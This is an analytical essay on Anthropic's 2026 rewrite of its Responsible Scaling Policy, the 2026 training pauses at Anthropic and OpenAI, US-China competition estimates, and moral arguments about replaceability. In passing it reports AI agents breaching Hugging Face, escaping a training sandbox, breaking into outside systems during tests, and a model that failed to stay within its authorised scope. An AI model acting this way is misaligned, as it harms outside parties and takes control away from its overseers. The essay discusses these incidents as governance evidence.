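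One claim is that Anthropic could not have met the old policy's next security standard. People at Anthropic generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once models crossed the next thresholds, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of models doing so within two years. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting it almost as severely. He cites RAND's judgement that level 5 on its security scale is not currently possible. But according to Williams and Freund, the old policy's next standard corresponded to level 4, so RAND's judgement does not show that Anthropic could not have met it. The claim therefore depends on Karnofsky's own assessment, though he was well placed to make one.

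He also argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's view of the risks. If staff concluded that a model had crossed a threshold, the company might have to stop work, so they were under pressure to conclude that it had not. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated research, the ability to do all the work of a junior remote researcher. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

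A critic could read the same announcement as evidence that Anthropic dropped its promise just as the promise was about to constrain it. The dates are some evidence against this reading. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025, and Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, says in an exchange reprinted by thezvi that many staff could read early discussion of a similar policy in January 2025. Opus 4.6 was then about a year away, though the company's leaders could already see that its models would reach the thresholds.

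Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which required many departments with other priorities to cooperate. He thinks a public target works when it is ambitious but achievable, and that the rules for the next thresholds failed because they were not achievable.

The Roadmap gives some early evidence for this view. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed one of its goals in October 2026, nearly three months early. It had built an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons safeguards, and judged it against the results of its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find such weaknesses. So a company can meet a demanding safety goal without threatening to pause if it fails. But Anthropic chose a goal it thought it could reach, and also set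 the test for whether it had been met.

Williams and Freund reach a similar conclusion to Karnofsky's. They think dropping the promise openly was better than keeping it and pausing, which would have made Anthropic fall behind, or keeping it and using the exception, which would have given Anthropic an incentive to claim it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They also think Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on anyone else, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of its most capable models.

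Karnofsky's account suggests that competition mattered, but indirectly. Anthropic dropped the promise as the threshold approached and after its own staff had complained, as we would expect if the promise was infeasible. But the security standard was unattainable only if Anthropic kept developing AI at full speed. It might have met the standard by pausing for several years, and it was unwilling to do so partly because it expected its rivals to keep going. Its investors might well have objected to such a long pause even if it had no rivals, and the public evidence does not show how much each consideration mattered.

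### Karnofsky on being the first to defect

In defending the change, Karnofsky addressed the concern that Anthropic was signalling it would be the first to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. He replied that the company had given up a fixed promise but had not decided to go ahead whatever the risk, and said he would not want it to build high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible. He also strongly denied that the situation was a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the frontier would see one developer's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He did not name these companies, and he acknowledged that this could change.

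His reason, as it stands, does not support his denial, because every player in a prisoner's dilemma sees a rival's restraint as an opportunity but would still prefer mutual restraint to a race.

Karnofsky may mean that some of Anthropic's rivals would not want joint restraint. Suppose a company valued a joint race at 4 instead of 1, because it expected to win or did not believe in the danger. It would then prefer a joint race to joint restraint, which is worth 3 in the earlier example. It would have no reason to agree to restraint, so Anthropic would have had no cooperation with it to betray. This is a good answer to the charge of defection if all of Anthropic's close rivals think this way. If only one does, Anthropic might still have reached an understanding with the others, though that one company could have spoiled it.

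### What the critics say, and the replies

Some of the harshest critics agree that Anthropic had to abandon the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where people debate AI safety, wants Anthropic to stop building more capable models altogether, yet he called the old policy "obviously unworkable". He thinks the company was right to drop it but should still be held accountable for breaking its word. thezvi largely agrees, and credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had a model that the old rules would have stopped.

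Their main complaint is that Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding. Habryka says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself tied so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly rebuked someone who had found the conditions for a pause unclear, telling him they were "very clear". People outside the company understood the policy the same way. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, co-director Sarah Myers West summarises it as a promise that if Anthropic could no longer be sure of controlling its models, it "would stop building them". According to Semafor, an Anthropic board member also used the image of the mast, to describe what the new policy avoids.

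Hubinger replied that he had meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them. That is a plausible reading of his comment, but it does not explain what Habryka says he heard in conversation. Thomas conceded more, writing that the first RSP and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments look more ironclad than they turned out to be. He said this showed poor judgement and that he was among those at fault. Karnofsky also wishes the original policy had not given this impression, and Habryka agrees that Karnofsky never encouraged it.

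A broken promise does more harm when people have acted on it. One critic wrote that people had made career decisions because of the pause promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic had used it to recruit people who cared about safety, to dismiss critics, and to promote voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what, or of who had relied on it. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment, but thought the earlier belief that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more. In thezvi's view, that makes matters worse, because Anthropic also let people base important decisions on that belief and later said it had never made such a promise.

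Habryka also argues that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky objects that Anthropic could not do so easily, since the rewrite took about a year of hard work. But everyone who had to agree was part of the company's own governance. Under the policy's rules, the chief executive and the official in charge of the RSP propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic must publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect. Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite on 24 February, the day Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect, which gave the public the minimum notice that the rules require.

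Defenders answer that the policy was always meant to change. Anthropic calls it a "living document", and Karnofsky says he would never have agreed to a policy that could change only in its details. Critics accept that everyone expected revisions, but they thought Anthropic would adjust its tests and safeguards as it learned more. For many of them, the promise to pause was the reason to have an RSP at all. thezvi adds that the first version set a higher bar for changing its commitments than Anthropic ultimately applied.

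Another defence is that RSPs were supposed to work through regulation. Companies would try out safety rules, and governments would make the useful ones compulsory. Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals, and that he and METR had discussed escape clauses from the start. METR's first article on RSPs did suggest such a clause, but METR wanted a company that used it to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic instead rewrote the policy, which let it drop the promise without having to give that warning. Karnofsky would answer that no warning was needed, because he does not think that today's models pose a high risk.

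Williams and Freund argue that if the real problem is that no company can hold back alone, Anthropic should have been pressing much harder for regulation. Anthropic has done more since then. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November 2026 Amodei proposed letting regulators block even the internal training of models they consider too dangerous.

In the autumn, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode's criticisms of Anthropic still included the rewritten RSP, along with the company's leaked draft bill, which would override many state AI laws. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei responded by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including supporting California's AI law and delaying Mythos.

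Most people in this dispute have an interest in how it turns out. Kaplan, Karnofsky, Hubinger and Thomas work for Anthropic, which has since filed to go public. METR helped to invent RSPs. Habryka had argued for years that such promises would not hold, so the change supports his view. Williams and Freund, who study company safety policies for a living, have a less obvious stake. They disliked the rewrite at first but came to mildly favour it as they worked.

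### Broken promise, amendment or defection

On the public evidence, Anthropic amended its written policy without breaking it. Training or releasing a model that crossed a threshold without the required safeguards before 24 February would have broken the policy, and Anthropic says it did not do this. Opus 4.6 is the doubtful case, because Anthropic assessed the model itself and found the assessment difficult. Proof that the model could already do the work of a junior researcher would reopen the question. Anthropic also did not use the policy's escape clause, and by its own account could not have, because the situation the clause was meant for had not arisen.

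An amendment that follows the policy's rules can still break a promise made outside the policy. If someone authorized to speak for Anthropic assured a recruit that the company would pause rather than weaken the policy, and the recruit took the job because of that assurance, Anthropic broke its word to that recruit. Habryka's testimony and Thomas's concessions make it fairly likely that this happened, but nobody has yet proved it by publishing the emails or naming the people involved.

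The case for calling the change a defection is weaker, because it depends on whether the restraint was shared. Anthropic's October 2024 exception shows that its restraint depended on its rivals' conduct, but there is no comparable evidence that its rivals held back because Anthropic did. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by March 2026, according to Williams and Freund, and many used Anthropic's as a model. However, a company can copy another's rules without making its own restraint depend on them.

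A company can also drop a promise to hold back and still hold back. In November, Anthropic postponed its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei announced the delay without making it conditional on his rivals' actions. Six weeks is much shorter than the several-year pause Karnofsky thought the old policy might require. thezvi has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period when doing so seriously hurts the company.

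Williams and Freund feared, as did thezvi, that other developers would treat the change as permission to weaken their own promises. There is no public sign that any of them did so for that reason. OpenAI's promise to halt development at its Critical threshold was still in force in September 2026, and the company began rewriting its framework that summer, after the breach at Hugging Face. But a company that followed Anthropic would have little reason to say so, and the evidence would probably be in its internal discussions from the weeks after 24 February.

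## What happened when companies slowed down in 2026

Within six months of Anthropic's policy change, Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some of their training, and by the end of November each had held back again. If restraint only puts companies at a disadvantage, both should have fallen behind rivals that carried on. The evidence is limited because the slowdowns were short and close together, but it comes from real companies with money at stake.

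| What the company held back | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: release of Claude Mythos | February to June | The model's hacking abilities |
| OpenAI: some training, including its largest planned run | At least two weeks in August | Its models' breach of Hugging Face, and the abilities of its new model, Astra |
| Anthropic: some cybersecurity tests and riskier training | Several weeks in the summer | Its models' break-ins to outside systems during tests |
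| OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models | From September, until it had added safeguards | An agent's escape from its training environment |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | The model's failure to keep within its authorised scope |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | A higher standard of security and alignment |
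| Anthropic: use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | A first step towards limiting how fast AI improves itself |

### Forced pauses and chosen ones

A company whose AI agents have just broken into another firm's systems has good reason to pause out of self-interest, since a second breach could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. Its pause is therefore weak evidence that it would give anything up for safety. But a forced pause can still show how much a company loses by pausing. In one respect it is better evidence of this than a voluntary delay, because a company that chooses when to pause can wait until it would lose little.

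OpenAI's August pause was at least partly forced in this sense. The company stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. It began releasing Astra six days after restarting that run.

OpenAI paused again in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, "at a real competitive cost" that OpenAI did not quantify. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Shelving the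 model was closer to a free choice than the pause was, because OpenAI had found the fault before release.

Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos, and did so for longer than either company paused its training. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's attack on Anthropic's safety claims, Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, Anthropic's rivals used the time to catch up. Even though Anthropic was withholding the model, an unauthorised group gained access to it on the day the company announced it.

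Anthropic also chose to delay pretraining, at least by its own account. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that no incident, or credible concern about one, led to the decision. He writes that the company wanted time to protect its model weights, the files needed to run a copy of the model, and to improve alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* partly supports him. It reports that Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares to the public, described the delay separately from the tests and training it had suspended after its models' break-ins.

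Amodei's explanation is compatible with self-interest. Mathur reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and a thief who copied its weights would get for free what the company had spent a fortune to develop. Better security therefore protects Anthropic's lead as well as the public. The delay was still useful, but a purely commercial company might also have invested some of the six weeks in security.

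The 14-day rule is harder to explain commercially. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it covers any model that advances the frontier. The rule therefore slows the work on which Anthropic has staked its future. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the prospectus as saying that AI that improves AI is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it.

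### Offers to hold back together

In June, Anthropic had argued against pausing alone, saying that this would change who led the field without starting the wider deliberation it wanted. According to Quartz (2026), it thought a credible slowdown required several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. It also said that training runs are easy to hide and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". Anthropic said it would expect to slow down if others did. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", and with conditions this demanding, it committed Anthropic to very little.

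Employees made a similar point in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July. They were in a weaker position because, although the signers build the models, few of them decide when to train one.

Amodei's first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, followed in September. As Amodei summarises it in the sequel, he proposed that:

- companies give embedded evaluators the access that employees have
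- democratic governments and the industry together govern the pace of AI
- the United States seek safety coordination with China while keeping its controls on chip exports

The evaluators were the only commitment Anthropic made without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a gate for frontier models in July, according to Tech Trenches. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported, though he also said that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

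Admitting evaluators is the best example from 2026 of one developer going first and a rival following. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI has an agreement with four outside evaluators. But the White House accord, which both companies signed, recommended similar steps, so OpenAI might have acted without Anthropic's example. Admitting evaluators is also a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. It matters mainly because Anthropic's June offer depended on verification, which nobody could provide at the time.

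On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future, and they asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. They proposed shared standards to protect cautious developers from losing ground, but conceded, in a passage quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, that the standards will take some judgement to interpret. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

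OpenAI also complained that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In the assurance game, a developer that cannot tell what its rivals are doing may reasonably refuse to hold back, but OpenAI still paused in September, when it thought the danger was serious enough. It now publishes its scores on perplexity, the measure of text prediction on which it wants to base the limits, even though they are commercially sensitive because rivals can use them to judge how fast OpenAI is advancing.

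The waiting periods give a rough measure of how much more restraint Anthropic is willing to exercise alongside other developers than alone. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, between 16 and 23 per cent as long. The difference may reflect caution about an experiment as well as fear of rivals, but we would expect it from a company that thinks it can risk only a little restraint alone.

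### Looking for lost ground

Anthropic's revenue grew fastest while the company was withholding Mythos. Revenue rose by 145 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and by 45 per cent in the third, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) puts the company's revenue over nine months at $33.2 billion, and Mowshowitz puts the third quarter at $16.8 billion. These figures imply about $4.8 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second.

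That doesn't prove that withholding Mythos cost Anthropic no revenue. Revenue might have grown even faster with the model on sale, and losing a lead in spring may not reduce sales until summer. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic did struggle compared with OpenAI in the third quarter, but he offers other explanations. Customers disliked several Claude models, Fable (another Claude model) had problems with data retention, and Astra was impressive. According to Yeni Şafak, OpenAI had also cut its prices by four-fifths in July.

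OpenAI gained on Anthropic in the quarter when it first paused, which makes Mowshowitz's explanation hard to reconcile with the view that a pause must hurt the company that makes it. The two-week pause was probably too short to matter for a model that was already nearly finished.

The longer pause that began in September is more informative. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. 9to5Google reported that Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. Meanwhile, OpenAI was not offering GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may well have lost ground, but its rivals had probably been preparing these models for months, so the releases are not evidence that they sped up to take advantage of the pause.

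OpenAI's difficulties may also have made it easier for Anthropic to delay, since a company loses less by waiting when its closest rival is waiting too. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, notes that OpenAI had been forced to slow down by about the same amount that autumn. Amodei did not give this as a reason, and the delay he announced does not depend on what OpenAI does, but a developer in an assurance game would be expected to notice a rival's slowdown.

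Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the usual gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. The commercial cost is harder to estimate, but Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue last quarter. The company's revenue in the third quarter was about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model would raise that by a fifth, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $1.6 billion, or 9 per cent of a quarter's revenue. The loss would be smaller if other research made up some of the lost time, and larger if customers left for a rival and didn't come back.

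Investors did not appear to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on the day of the essay, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The rise is poor evidence that investors reward restraint. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus on 26 October, so investors already knew the main cost. Tech Trenches also points out that the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, which forced index funds to buy the shares. The price had risen only about 7 per cent that morning. Even after the jump, it was below the roughly $111 opening price on the first day of trading, 19 November.

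The prospectus is the closest thing to an official statement that safety precautions make Anthropic lose ground to competitors. In it the company warns that its precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that take fewer, as Yeni Şafak quotes it, and that pauses could delay revenue. But companies planning to go public commonly disclose a long list of risks, as Jay Ritter, who studies such offerings at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The warning shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought the company could lose ground, but it includes no estimate of how much.

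Anthropic is also better protected from impatient shareholders than most companies. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the law requires the company to balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Its co-founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the board. Even if Anthropic can withstand a six-week delay, a company with ordinary shareholders might not be able to.

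A company that delays can lose ground to its rivals without making the world less safe. RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether by supposing that AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly and 60 per cent if someone else does. Suppose Anthropic and its rivals are equally likely to finish first, so the overall chance is 70 per cent. If a delay cuts Anthropic's chance of finishing first from 50 to 45 per cent, the overall chance stays at 70 per cent if the delay also raises the chance that Anthropic's own system goes well from 80 to just over 82 per cent. All these numbers are guesses, but they show that even someone who trusts Anthropic more than its rivals could favour a delay that reduces its lead.

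### Doubts about the pauses

Outsiders have only Anthropic's word that it delayed anything. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the training start. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. In that case, Anthropic would be calling an ordinary stage of its work a delay.

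There are some checks on faking a delay. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, which is why Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something. A third commenter argues that an employee who knew the delay was a sham could expose it. Embedded evaluators could in principle confirm both the plan and the starting date. METR's researchers carried out the most thorough outside review so far, but they finished their work inside Anthropic on 29 October, which was too early to help.

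METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, a company that stopped all its work for six weeks would still make about 1.8 times as much progress over the year as it had the year before, and Anthropic stopped much less than that.

Anthropic also went on selling its current models, and Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay does not affect their availability. Critics take this as a sign that the restraint is painless. But pretraining comes early in a model's development, so any loss will come only when the next model reaches customers late. Withholding Mythos hurt Anthropic sooner, and Tech Trenches observes that those four months earned the company far less publicity than the six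 weeks did.

The 14-day rule is weaker because it exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Anthropic decides which research counts. The same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, so a company in a hurry could relabel much of its work as safety research. Anthropic has not said that anyone outside the company will check which projects use a new model during the two weeks. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he regards the rule as an experiment.

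Another objection is that Anthropic talks about slowing down in order to get rules that would hamper its competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused it of such regulatory capture in October 2025, more than a year before the delay. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's June proposals would bring the same accusation. The objection has some merit, because a company that has just raised $81 billion can pay for government tests and resident evaluators more easily than a smaller firm trying to reach the frontier. Anthropic's leaked draft bill was also much milder than what Amodei asked for in November. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of very large harm.

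Amodei can reply that his rules would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, and would affect Anthropic first. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, which a company seeking comfortable federal rules would be unlikely to request. The charge and the reply can both be partly true, since a rule that protects the public may also protect established firms. For the causal question, Anthropic's motive matters less than whether it really lost anything, which cannot be determined from its lobbying.

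Some critics think the steps are sincere but far too small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes much of Amodei's essay but thinks that even the best practices Anthropic hopes to spread are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He also argues that if a company can set an example from behind, as Amodei concedes, Anthropic could accept losing more ground than it has.

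### Whether China would catch up

The most common argument in Washington against slowing down concerns China. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, estimates that the United States would probably keep its lead even if its whole AI industry slowed down, because Chinese developers owe much of their progress to American models.

ChinaTalk calls this dependence "drafting," after cyclists who ride in a leader's slipstream. One form is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Followers can also copy proven methods, buy training data after the price has fallen, or steal secrets.

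The estimate starts from computing power:

1. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much of it as the Chinese ones, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank.
2. On past trends, an advantage of that size should put them about 13 months ahead.
3. The institute estimates that distillation wins back about 6.5 of those months for China.
4. That leaves a gap of six or seven months, close to the average of seven that the research institute Epoch AI finds between the two countries' released models.

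ChinaTalk suggests the true lead is probably about two months longer, because American companies delay releasing their best models. It also suggests that drafting as a whole is worth more than distillation alone.

It considers two ways of slowing down. If American companies only delayed their releases, Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. An extra six-month delay would deprive them of about six months of material, so the real gap might hardly change. If companies instead limited their computing power or their use of AI in research, they would lose part of their lead, but less than one might expect, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last.

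The size of the second effect depends a lot on how drafting works. Sixteen is two doubled three times, so if every doubling of computing power is worth the same, each adds about 3.25 months. An American industry that gave up half its computing power would then be 9.75 months ahead before drafting. If drafting always cuts the lead by 6.5 months, 3.25 months remain. If it halves the lead, nearly five months remain. Giving up three quarters of the computing power would leave a lead of about three months if drafting halves the lead, and none if it always cuts 6.5 months. ChinaTalk's conclusion is therefore more reliable for modest restrictions than for severe ones.

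Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences against distillation have cut the data that distillers can harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, and OpenAI says its testers' success in recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. If such defences hold, China's lag would grow, perhaps to 13 or 14 months, but an American release delay would no longer slow China down much. ChinaTalk doubts that the defences will hold completely, because customers have to see the code a model writes and the steps it takes, and a rival can train on those.

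American companies could keep their technical lead and still lose customers. Freely downloadable models, many of them Chinese, trail closed ones by only about four months, according to Epoch AI figures reported in Yeni Şafak. If American companies delayed the release of every new model by an extra six months, buyers might for a time find the free models better. ChinaTalk expects the American companies to lose some revenue but doubts that all of the lost revenue would go to Chinese developers.

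None of this makes it safe for one American company to slow down alone. Its closest rivals are within a few months of it, have plenty of computing power and do their own research, so they would lose little if it stopped releasing models. ChinaTalk's analysis counts against the claim that America cannot slow down without an agreement with China, but it doesn't lessen Anthropic's fear of OpenAI or OpenAI's fear of Google.

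### How much a few overlapping cases can prove

OpenAI and Anthropic, each the obvious comparison for the other, slowed down in the same few months. If both lose six weeks, neither falls behind the other, so comparing them would reveal no harm from slowing down, even if doing so alone would have badly hurt either company. Google and Meta are also imperfect comparisons, because Google at first restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon and Meta delayed Muse.

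The number of cases is also small. Suppose such a pause makes a company lose its position one time in three. There would still be about a 13 per cent chance that five independent pauses led to no such loss, and these were not independent. They were also short, and companies may have been willing to pause only because they expected to resume work soon. We can infer little about a pause of several years from a six-week delay that does little damage.

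Stronger evidence may come in 2027. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. If it extends the delay while OpenAI and Google train at full speed, it will be holding back alone for longer than planned, and its customers will be able to compare its next model with whatever its rivals have released in the meantime.

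## The argument that someone else will do it anyway

A developer that could hold back without losing any ground might still doubt that this would achieve anything. If a rival builds the same dangerous system a few months later, the public seems to end up in the same danger. The replaceability argument is the claim that an act is permissible, or less wrong, because someone else would have done it anyway. It has four steps:

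1. If I do not build this system, someone else will.
2. The outcome will then be at least as bad as if I had built it.
3. An act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse than it would otherwise have been.
4. It is therefore not wrong for me to build the system.

Evidence can support or undermine the predictions in steps 1 and 2, but people can reject step 3, a moral principle, whatever the evidence shows.

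The argument has three versions. In the no-difference version, the outcome is the same whoever builds the system, so building it does no harm. In the worse-replacement version, the other builder would be more careless, so building the system does good and may even be a duty. Anthropic leaned towards this version when it gave up its pause pledge. In the inevitability version, the builder can admit that building the system is wrong and claims only that he is not to blame, because it was going to exist whatever he did.

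### Whether an act is wrong only if it makes things worse

If step 3 were true, hardly any act would be wrong. The philosopher Jonathan Glover made this point in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation: Glover, 2003). A scientist who develops chemical weapons may truthfully say that someone else would do the work if he refused. But someone is also always willing to work as a hired killer or a police torturer, and most people would not accept the excuse from either of them.

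The best-known example comes from Bernard Williams's half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. His health is poor, and his wife has to go out to work, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George is opposed to such weapons, but the older man says that the laboratory will carry on without him and that the post will go to a chemist with no scruples, who would probably push the research along faster.

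Utilitarians judge an act by how much happiness it produces for everyone affected, so they would tell George to take the job. Williams thinks they would be wrong. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments he has built his life on. If he has to drop it whenever someone else's plans change the calculation, other people's projects determine what he does. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity. He does not mean that George would feel bad, because a utilitarian could include that unhappiness in the calculation.

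Williams accepts that other considerations can outweigh integrity. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if a visitor, Jim, will shoot one. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, but he does not think the answer is obvious.

The size of a possible AI disaster makes a developer's choice look more like Jim's than George's, but the captives will certainly die if Jim refuses, whereas a developer relies on its own forecast of what a rival will do. The captives are also begging Jim to accept, while a developer has not asked most of the people it puts at risk.

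The objection from integrity is also weaker for a chief executive than for George. George would betray his convictions by taking the job, whereas an executive who has spent years trying to build powerful AI safely might betray theirs by stopping. The objection applies better to an engineer who joined a company to reduce the dangers of AI and is then told to speed up its development.

Glover doubts that integrity should count for so much. He discusses a principle from Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that a lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not through me. Someone who acts on it avoids doing wrong himself, but others will probably suffer as a result. If Jim simply could not bring himself to shoot, Glover would think an admirable trait was too strong in him. If Jim refused in order to preserve his integrity, Glover would compare him to the old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov*.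 As an angel pulls her from a lake of fire by an onion, she kicks away the other sinners who are clinging to it, and the onion breaks.

Even people who care only about outcomes have reason to reject step 3 as it stands. Suppose two men shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither man made the outcome worse, given what the other did, so step 3 implies that neither did wrong. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) calls that conclusion absurd and proposes that an act that harms no one by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The set includes only the acts of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, so it excludes what bystanders did.

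Parfit's proposal applies more easily to AI developers than to George because several companies are in fact building frontier systems, just as both men in Parfit's example shoot. If George takes the job, the keener chemist never works on weapons, so it is hard to say that the two caused harm together.

Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), an unfinished draft, he says that the two gunmen together act wrongly, but that neither does so individually if judged only by the difference his shot made. He treats blame separately, as depending on what each man was trying to do. Two strangers who each set out to kill are both guilty of attempted murder. If they agreed in advance that both would shoot, each also did wrong by agreeing, because his agreement made the other man's shot more likely.

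The dispute continued after the draft. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) cites both Frank Jackson, whose work had influenced Parfit's retreat, and Ben Eggleston, who published a refutation of Jackson in 2000.

In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what they intentionally help a group to do, whether or not their own contribution changed the result. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew made much difference. On this view, an engineer shares responsibility for what her company builds even if the company could have quickly replaced her. His argument is harder to apply to rival companies, because they are trying to beat each other rather than carrying out a common plan as the bomber crews were.

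### When building lowers the risk

The worse-replacement version is less vulnerable to these objections than the no-difference version, because its supporters claim to be preventing harm. Whether they are depends on how likely a replacement is and how much more dangerous its system would be. Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if a certain developer builds it. If that developer abstains, a replacement builds the system with probability *r*, and the replacement's system has a 12 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If nobody builds it, there is no disaster.

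Abstaining therefore leaves a risk of 12*r* per cent. Building lowers the risk only if 12*r* is greater than 10, so *r* must exceed about 83 per cent. A developer that is 80 per cent sure of being replaced, by someone it rightly considers more dangerous, still makes a disaster more likely by building.

The developer's entry may also raise the overall risk by bringing in money and talent or by frightening its rivals into hurrying. If the chance of disaster is 13 per cent when the developer builds, abstaining is safer at any *r*, because the risk after abstaining is never more than 12 per cent.

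| Chance that a replacement builds (*r*) | Risk if the developer abstains | Risk if it builds | Risk if it builds and speeds up the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 10% | 13% |
| 80% | 9.6% | 10% | 13% |
| 95% | 11.4% | 10% | 13% |
| 100% | 12% | 10% | 13% |

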